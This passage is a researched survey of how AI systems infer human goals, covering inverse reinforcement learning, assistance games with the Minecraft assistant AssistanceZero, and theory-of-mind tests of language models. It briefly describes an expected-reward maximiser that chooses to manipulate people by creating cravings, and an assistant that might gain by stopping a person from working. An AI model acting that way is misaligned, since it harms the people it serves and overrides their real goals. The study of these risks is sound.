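Their result also concerns behaviour alone. They describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she calls his bet after judging the hand by the cards, she expects to win and wants the money, but if she judged it by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. Her call fits both explanations. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning might be able to tell which was right, provided they knew what the symbols in it stood for. For a human player, that means knowing what her brain activity represents.

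A more radical possibility is that people have no underlying reward function to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their society, and construct their preferences along the way. It appeals to Occam's razor, since it needs neither a mechanism that maximises utility nor a utility function for each context. This resembles the first row of the table, where the reward is zero and the planner accounts for all behaviour. Unlike that degenerate planner, it is a serious psychological theory, but its appeal to simplicity is similar. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, simplicity would favour such an account whether or not people had goals.

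Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, which must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this "easy" problem wide open. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic them. To do better, the machine needs to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, so he considers the model of error "the main affair".

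Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. This makes the impossibility result less important in practice, but it also weakens the case for goal inference, which is most useful where a machine has to act in situations people haven't already handled well.

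### What a wrong model of people costs

No model of human error will be exactly right, and a slightly wrong one may lead a learner to infer badly wrong goals. A student might revise every evening for 99 days and sit an exam on the hundredth. The theory that she enjoys revising predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. The theory that she wants to pass predicts all 100, but a small flaw in its account of how she plans could erase that advantage, and the learner would then conclude that she enjoys revising. Procrastination causes the opposite mistake. A learner that allows only for random slips would conclude that someone who puts off a tax return until the last day doesn't care about it.

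A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the robot's assumed options under their true reward function, so the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

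*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that had a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that always assumed noisy rationality. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. The learner that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the two rewards were nearly equal. Across the experiments, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some biases even made goals easier to infer, as long as the learner's model included them.

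Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. One that assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best course of action as long as the person's most frequent choice in each situation is the best one for them. It will also rank all other courses of action correctly if its only error is the value of β. The value of β mattered in the cake example because the learner had seen only one choice. If it knew that the person picked cake 27% of the time, it would conclude with any positive β that they preferred salad. No positive β would give the right answer for a dieter who gives in to temptation most of the time.

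None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate either. If a student cares less about next month than about tonight, but the learner assumes she cares about both equally, it may infer from an evening of television that she is indifferent to her exam. This result applies when the inferred reward function must have exactly the same optimal behaviour as the true one, but Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

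In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the all-or-nothing test with a measure of distance between reward functions. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a bad case. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. In their illustration, a narrow band of actions becomes a billion times more likely than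 under the model. People are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

Hong and colleagues show that, under a further condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model of the person. They measure the model's error by how much its predicted action probabilities differ from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to reward. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

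Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship in three grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer one number, such as the position of the pad. In the mazes, simulated people underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a clone on their combined attempts. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards the clone, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sudden failures.

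These findings are encouraging for tasks with one unknown number, but they don't settle the dispute. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers enormously without changing the person's preferences, while two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close but imply opposite choices. The disagreement is partly due to the groups asking different questions, since Skalse and Abate study what could go wrong with a slightly mistaken model, while Hong and colleagues study what tends to go wrong with a few plausible mistakes.

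### Narrowing the candidates

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which is enough to rule out the perfect minimiser. Others are contentious, such as those about whether a dieter's plans or lunches are the better guide to what the dieter wants.

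Researchers can build assumptions about how people plan into the model. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people as planners with limited foresight who act on partial plans and then replan, so their system can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns how behaviour relates to reward from cases in which the reward is already known. Someone must still decide what the people in those cases wanted, and that normative judgement becomes part of the training data.

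The right assumptions also depend on how much the person knows about their own situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still working out how to get what they want. If the value learner assumes only that the person's choices approach the best ones over time, it can discover their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the rest. It can learn much more by assuming that the person is noisily rational, but to fit that assumption perfectly, the person would have to know the exact value of every option, which someone who is still learning doesn't.

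Another reply combines different kinds of evidence. Suppose the dieter also orders salad in a grocery delivery a week ahead, when no cake is in view. If cake tempts the dieter only when it is nearby, this order helps distinguish the two explanations, which the choice of cake could not do. At β = 1, the order raises the probability that the dieter's goal is health from 80% to 92%. This conclusion still rests on the normative assumption that choices made in advance reveal goals better than choices made at the counter. A pleasure-seeker who buys vegetables to impress a flatmate would place the same order.

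What people say is also evidence of their goals, and the earlier 80% probability for health came from a remark about a diet. Suppose the two goals were equally likely before the remark, and that 80% of people who want health would make it, compared with 20% of those who want pleasure. Bayes' rule then gives 80% for health. But in an office where people often claim to be dieting, perhaps 60% of those who want pleasure would say the same. The remark then raises the probability of health only to 57%, and after the cake it falls to 33%. A learner that uses what people say as well as what they do needs a model of why they say it, and that model can also be wrong.

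For simpler goals, language can help a lot. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) trained a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A demonstration in which the arm curves around the laptop might mean that the user wants the mug kept away from the laptop, close to the person, or on a curved path. If the user adds "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, in this case those giving the positions of the arm and the laptop. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when the irrelevant numbers do. This guards against misleading cues like the brake light.

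Instructions can be ambiguous too. If the user says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the arm was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. An earlier method that gave the instruction to the reward function as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well as Hwang and colleagues' method. On a real robot, they used the learned reward functions to choose among recorded movements. The gap between the chosen movements and the best available was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method, or 59.4% smaller when the researchers supplied the correct list of relevant numbers.

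Masked IRL infers a user's goal from demonstrations, with language as additional evidence. It doesn't train the robot to produce or follow explanations. The simulated users' preferences were combinations of five features, such as distance from the laptop, so the true goal was always among the candidates. The system assumes that demonstrators are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes err. It can use the user's instruction to infer what the user cares about, but not to tell whether the user's movements were mistakes.

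A learner can also remain unsure and act accordingly. According to Toussaint, Russell proposes that systems start with great uncertainty about what people want and allow for noise in people's behaviour. Suppose an assistant is ordering the dieter's lunch. The right order earns 1 point, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking first loses 0.1 points. At β = 1, the assistant puts the chance that the dieter wants health at 60%, so ordering salad is worth 0.6 on average. Asking is worth 0.9, so it asks. At β = 5, it puts the chance that the dieter wants pleasure at 97%, so it orders cake without asking. Assistance games build this uncertainty into the relationship between person and machine, but an overconfident model of the person can remove it before it becomes useful.

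Continuing to consider unlikely goals is also risky, because the learner may be able to change what people want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example of manipulative advertising, a naive system sees people buy the product and concludes that they like it. A more careful system might assign only a 1% probability to cravings it has created counting as real goals. Suppose that helping someone with their existing goals is worth 10 points, while getting them hooked on something easy to supply is worth 1,000 points if the craving counts and 5 if it doesn't. The expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15 points, so a system that maximises expected reward will choose to manipulate.

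## A building assistant that infers the goal, compared with one that copies

A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward function as its own would end up wanting coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a different frame, in which the robot always aims to maximise the person's reward and gets better at this as it learns what the person wants. In their model, an assistance game, the robot models the person's reasons only in the sense that it infers a hidden goal. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) set out an earlier version with a finite list of possible goals.

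### Two players, one reward

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. That reward depends on θ, which describes the person's goal. Chance picks θ from a known range of possibilities at the start, and only the person sees it. The person's policy πᴴ chooses actions from the current state and θ, while the assistant's policy πᴿ has only the history of states and actions to go on. Together they earn

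J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the two players' actions, and γ discounts later rewards. E averages over the possible goals and all other random outcomes. An assistant policy that maximizes J for a given πᴴ is a best response to that person.

The shared reward gives the assistant a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples and earn 1.02 points. A robot that expects people to work as if alone would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person instead makes one of each, they earn 0.02 points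 less, but the robot concludes that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best response to a person who acts as if alone, so it can misinterpret the actions of someone who is trying to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what an action reveals about a goal depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

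Fern and colleagues avoid this complication by giving the person a fixed policy, which need not be a good one. They prove that even then, finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. But Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) reported in *AssistanceZero* that experiments still involved fewer than 20 possible goals, and they built a test with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

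### A house that only the builder can see

The test takes place in Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid where each location holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The goal θ is a blueprint of a house, which the builder sees as a transparent overlay. The assistant sees only the grid and the builder's actions.

Let d(s, θ) be the edit distance, the smallest number of blocks that must be placed or broken to turn the current state s into the house θ. If the players' actions lead to state s′, the reward is d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ), so a correct change earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. Laidlaw and colleagues took the blueprints from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked, and kept the test houses separate from the training houses.

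Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. Early in training, the assistant had too little information about the house to place blocks correctly, so it usually lost points by building and learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when they rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right kind of block. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the person from working.

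Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules. A building assistant can't, because it doesn't know what the builder will do next or whether a block belongs in the house. AssistanceZero's network predicts both. From the history so far, it estimates:

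- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come
- how likely each kind of block is at each location in the finished house
- what the builder will do next.

To choose an action, the program simulates possible futures. It picks a candidate action for the assistant, samples the builder's response from its predictions, and works out how the grid would change. It scores the change by averaging the reward over the possible houses. For example, if an empty location has a 70% chance of needing planks and a 30% chance of staying empty, placing planks there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The simulation continues until it reaches a position that is new to the search, where the program adds the network's estimate of future reward. It then uses the total to update the estimated value of every action that led there. After 100 simulations, the program favours the actions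 it has tried most often, which are generally the ones that scored well.

The network then trains on the results, learning to match the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the builder's moves and the blueprint. The assistant has no access to the blueprint while it is helping, but the training program does, so the network can learn to infer goals from examples with known answers. This largely avoids the ambiguity in IRL, because the training supplies both a range of realistic goals and a model of how builders pursue them.

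Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on unseen houses with a simulated builder, a clone of human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well in testing when the network chose actions directly, without search. The network had learned its policy by imitating the search. It resembles a clone trained with DAgger, since the search had supplied the right action in situations the assistant itself had reached. Copying can evidently produce a good assistant if the demonstrator is a planner that infers goals and there are enough demonstrations.

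### The simulated builder is partly a clone

AssistanceZero needs a simulated builder to practise with, and the assistant may fail with real people if the simulation is unrealistic. To create the simulated builder, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In nine of these the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

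They compared three kinds of builder. The first learned only to maximise reward, and one version approximated the noisily rational person of standard inverse reinforcement learning. The second was a behavioural clone of the recorded players. The third used piKL, a method from earlier game-playing research that searches for actions that earn reward and uses a clone's predictions to steer the search towards what a person would do. The table gives results for builders working alone. Lower cross-entropy means better predictions of what real people did.

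| Builder | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behavioural clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximisers built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The clone predicted individual actions best but fell behind when building a whole house, apparently because small errors compounded. piKL predicted people almost as well as the clone and built at close to human speed. Assistants trained with piKL builders did best overall when Laidlaw and colleagues paired them with other kinds of builder, and those trained with reward-maximisers did worst.

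So the assistant that infers goals depends on a model of people built partly by copying them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the clone helps supply the planner, the account of how people turn goals into actions. This was possible because the researchers had assigned the blueprints, so they knew what each player was trying to build, but nobody has comparable recordings of people pursuing what are known to be their true values.

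### The comparison with copying

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants using methods similar to those used for language models. For the first, which they call the pretrained assistant, they generated 10,000 sessions of a cloned builder working alone, removed the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This assistant works like autocomplete, building when it is confident about what the person would do next. For the second, they trained the pretrained assistant further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the experienced player's actions in the nine assisted sessions. They tried 540 combinations of training settings to find the best version.

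With a simulated piKL builder and unseen houses, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained, then SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero's lead in completion is about as large as the 2.4-percentage-point uncertainty in its figure, so it could be due to chance. The reduction in effort is much clearer. The builder took 66 fewer actions (27%) with AssistanceZero than when working alone, compared with four fewer with the SFT assistant.

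Sixteen people then each built the same house four times, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human assistant and alone. They did a practice round first, worked through the four conditions in random order and were told nothing about the assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the SFT assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

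This is good evidence that AssistanceZero is the better assistant, but weaker evidence that inferring goals is better than copying in general. The SFT assistant learned from only nine sessions of somebody helping, while AssistanceZero was trained on about eight million simulated steps of helping, with its predictions corrected against the true blueprint. A fairer test of copying would use far more demonstrations of good assistance. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their responses, because it is hard to judge a single Minecraft action in isolation, and more than half of an assistant's actions are usually just movement.

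The unseen houses are also a fairly mild test of how the assistant handles unfamiliar situations. They came from the same collection as the training houses and used the same block types and grid size. The assistant had to recognise new combinations of familiar features, and the study doesn't show how it would perform on a different kind of structure, such as a bridge.

### Lowering the wall

In one session that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, the assistant built the stone walls of a house one block too high. After the player broke just one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the others.

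Goal inference offers a simple explanation. Suppose the assistant initially gives a 75% chance that the walls should be four blocks high and a 25% chance that they should be three. Someone who wants four might break a top block by accident 1% of the time, while someone who wants three might break it 20% of the time. After the block breaks, Bayes' rule gives

P(three high) = (0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 87%

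Before the correction, removing another block from the top row would have lost 0.5 points on average. Afterwards it gains 0.87 − 0.13, or 0.74 points, so the assistant removes the rest of the row. These numbers are illustrative, and AssistanceZero's network doesn't apply the formula explicitly. But the network is trained to predict the whole house from the builder's actions, and in most houses the height of a wall in one place is good evidence of its height elsewhere.

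A copier could also learn to lower the wall if its demonstrations included enough helpers responding to corrections. Or it might learn a cruder rule, such as "when the player breaks a block, break the ones next to it". If the player broke a block to make a window, an assistant following that rule would knock down the surrounding wall, whereas one that had inferred the goal well should leave it alone. Since either assistant could lower the wall, that behaviour alone doesn't prove that the assistant was reasoning about the house.

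The example also assumes the player is honest. The simulated builders always tried to complete the blueprint, so the assistant did not need to learn that someone might break a block out of malice. If a vandal broke one block of a correct wall, the assistant might help demolish the rest. The SFT assistant would probably do less damage, if only because it does little overall.

### From blueprints to goals in words

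AssistanceZero started with the information that its user wanted a house and that every correct block was worth one point, so it only had to infer which house. The participants had a complete blueprint on the screen and no reason to change their minds. A value such as fairness has no blueprint, and people often disagree about whether a particular act is fair.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to language models by treating chat messages as actions and written task descriptions as possible goals. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask about unclear requests, and less to gain from merely appearing successful.

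Later work has begun to adapt assistance games to language, though without using AssistanceZero. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal is fixed and comes from a known list. In its example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for 12. The shopper doesn't mention that the cake must be dairy-free until the assistant asks a question. The system uses a language model to propose goals in words, discard those that no longer fit, and rank the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks, it matched users' intentions better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly. The users were simulated, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method finds the best possible policy.

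*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when an assistant should ask the user a question. Its system, REVOIR, keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it considers the answers the user might give and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of asking.

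Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A competing model, fine-tuned to ask questions that would help it imitate an assistant that already had access to the preferences, satisfied 44% of them. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% while asking about a fifth as many questions, although it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%. In a separate question-answering test, users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. With the small model used in this comparison, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could make corrections, because it took into account that it could learn from them, much as the Minecraft assistant did.

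*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that when GPT-4o, a model trained as an assistant, plays the user, it states its requests so clearly that the assistant's job becomes too easy. Using a model trained to imitate real users gave a more realistic estimate of how well assistants perform. As in Minecraft, copying people helped produce a better simulation of the person the assistant serves.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, paired real people with a robot in a construction task where each partner had a private view of the goal. A language model guided the robot, and one part of its reasoning used theory of mind to interpret the human partner's actions. Teams finished in fewer steps with this system than with a version that lacked the theory-of-mind part, and participants trusted it more.

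## Whether language models can read minds and use what they read

A system can misread people's goals if it ignores what they believe, as with the diner who wanted Japanese food. The system must both infer those beliefs correctly and use them. Suppose a shopper, Mary, buys a can of crisps that have gone mouldy. An assistant that correctly infers that she doesn't know about the mould should warn her before she opens the can.

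Theory-of-mind tests check whether someone can attribute beliefs correctly. In the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists devised for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children then say where Sally will look for it. Those who consider what Sally believes say the basket, while those who consider only where the marble is say the box. Sally's belief has to be false, because if she had watched the move, both groups would say the box.

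Language models do well on many tests of this kind, and some researchers came to see theory of mind as a by-product of learning language. Others quickly contested the strong form of that claim, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). One worry is that models have read many Sally–Anne stories in training. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may recognise the story's structure without tracking anyone's beliefs.

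### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Mary comes from a collection of 1,147 two-sentence stories that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built to test both attribution and its use. The first sentence of each story gives a fact that the main character has no way of noticing. The second says what the character does, and avoids words such as "sees" or "thinks" that would give the answer away. In Mary's story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and she picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

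- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (She will pay.)
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories about ten kinds of situation, such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws and the contents of locked phones. Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators approved in every respect.

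They tested 21 models released up to August 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the ten that scored above 95% on awareness, along with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
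| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |

Scores for seven of the ten models dropped by at least 30 points between awareness and behaviour. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, stayed above 80%. On judgement, eight of the ten did worse than chance. A model that scores 10% is making a systematic error, calling Mary's purchase unreasonable nine times out of ten, as though she knew what the first sentence of the story tells the reader. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings of the judgement question on three of the strongest models, and no score exceeded 30%. People who answered the questions for a sample of 50 stories were much more consistent across the three types.

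Part of the gap could have another explanation, because of the study's design. Every main character is unaware of the key fact, so the right answer about awareness is always "no" and the right judgement is always "reasonable". A model that tends to answer "no", and to judge behaviour unreasonable when a story contains something nasty, would do well on awareness and badly on judgement without taking Mary's beliefs into account. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the fact because a model could get those right from the facts alone. Including some would have shown how much of the gap comes from these tendencies.

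Mistakes like these could matter in practice. Gu and colleagues imagine an assistant that has read that a burger restaurant's food is contaminated with a growth hormone. If it wrongly predicts that Matt, an athlete who eats there, will refuse his burger, it has no reason to warn him. When he later fails a drug test, it may also conclude that he cheated.

### Missing ability or unused ability

Gu and colleagues then gave three of the models various kinds of help. For the reminder, they put the awareness question and the model's own answer before the next question. They also asked models to think step by step, with or without an instruction to consider what each person is aware of. Each cell shows the percentage correct on behaviour, then on judgement.

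| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Step by step, considering awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and considering awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

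Telling models what to reason about helped much more than asking them to reason in general. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o treated safety as the neighbour's main concern and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. When asked to consider what each person was aware of, it took into account that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and predicted an offer to help carry the toolbox.

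*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) sets out two hypotheses about results like these. The first is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction. The second is that they have the relevant knowledge but don't reliably use it unless something prompts them to. The first suggests building a better model, while the second suggests finding better ways to draw on the existing one.

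Saxena and colleagues' most striking case is Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour. Reminding the model of its answer about awareness raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. They also briefly retrained a small part of the model on one answered question before each test question. This raised the behaviour score to 37.1% on its own and to 69.7% with the reminder.

The improvement shows that the ordinary score understates what the model can do with help. It doesn't show that the model already had everything the task requires, because the reminder also adds the information that awareness is relevant. The remaining errors don't prove that an ability is missing either, since another form of help might remove them. Saxena and colleagues accept both points and leave the first hypothesis open.

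Two of their other results suggest that unused knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' failures. When they showed Llama a solved behaviour question from a similar situation, its behaviour score rose to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had started to reason from the character's point of view should have improved on both. In a separate test about how people's mental states change over five scenes, they gave models a table of the correct mental states in each scene. Llama's accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 35.7% to 42.2%. These models evidently had trouble using mental states even when they didn't have to infer them.

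The distinction matters less for a system that has to act on its own. Nobody will ask it whether Mary knows about the mould, so the ability to read minds has to include noticing that the question matters.

Saxena and colleagues' starting scores for Llama differ from those in the original study, which were 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. The most likely reason is the scoring method. Gu and colleagues had the model write "(A)" or "(B)". Saxena and colleagues instead added up the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the words of each option and counted the option with the higher total as its choice. This method can favour options that are short or commonly phrased. If a model gave every word a probability of one half, a four-word answer would get 1/16 and a six-word answer only 1/64, regardless of the story. The prompts also differed, and neither study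 isolates the cause. With a reminder, the two behaviour scores are close, at 59.8% in the original study and 63.2% in the later one. Both studies find a large gap, but its size depends on how the model is tested.

Saxena and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and used only multiple-choice questions.

### Practising for the test

If models fail to apply what they infer, one might train them on theory-of-mind questions. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and earned a point for each correct answer. They drew questions from three collections, FANToM, HiToM and ExploreToM, and trained seven versions, one for each possible combination of collections. They used a fourth, OpenToM,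 only for testing.

Training on a single collection raised the score on that collection from 27.0% to 91.5% for FANToM, from 44.4% to 82.9% for HiToM, and from 57.5% to 85.1% for ExploreToM. On OpenToM, the untrained model scored 59.2%, and the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The version trained on all three collections scored 59.4%.

The new skill didn't even carry over to a different question about the same material. FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave, so each person misses part of what the others say. The model trained on it correctly answered over 90% of two-choice questions about what someone believed. When Sarangi and Salam asked it to list everyone who knew a given fact or could answer a given question, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

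HiToM gives a clue to what the model learned instead. Its questions come in orders. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks an object is, a second-order question asks where Anne thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. People find higher orders harder, and so, broadly, did the untrained model. Training on the first three orders reversed the pattern:

| Order of question | Before training | After training on orders 1–3 |
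|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

A model that had learned to follow beliefs about beliefs shouldn't do better with four layers than with one. Sarangi and Salam conclude that their model had instead learned some regularity in the templated stories that predicts the answer better at higher orders. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut the first-order score to 35.0%. The model seems to have relied on a misleading cue, as the clone did with the brake light. The result concerns one small model and one training method, so larger models might learn something more general.

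### The newest models

Recent models still make many errors on some written tests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports results from September 2026 on 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. With a more structured procedure called HOPTRACE, all four scored between 70% and 73%. The main runs didn't use the models' extended thinking modes, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

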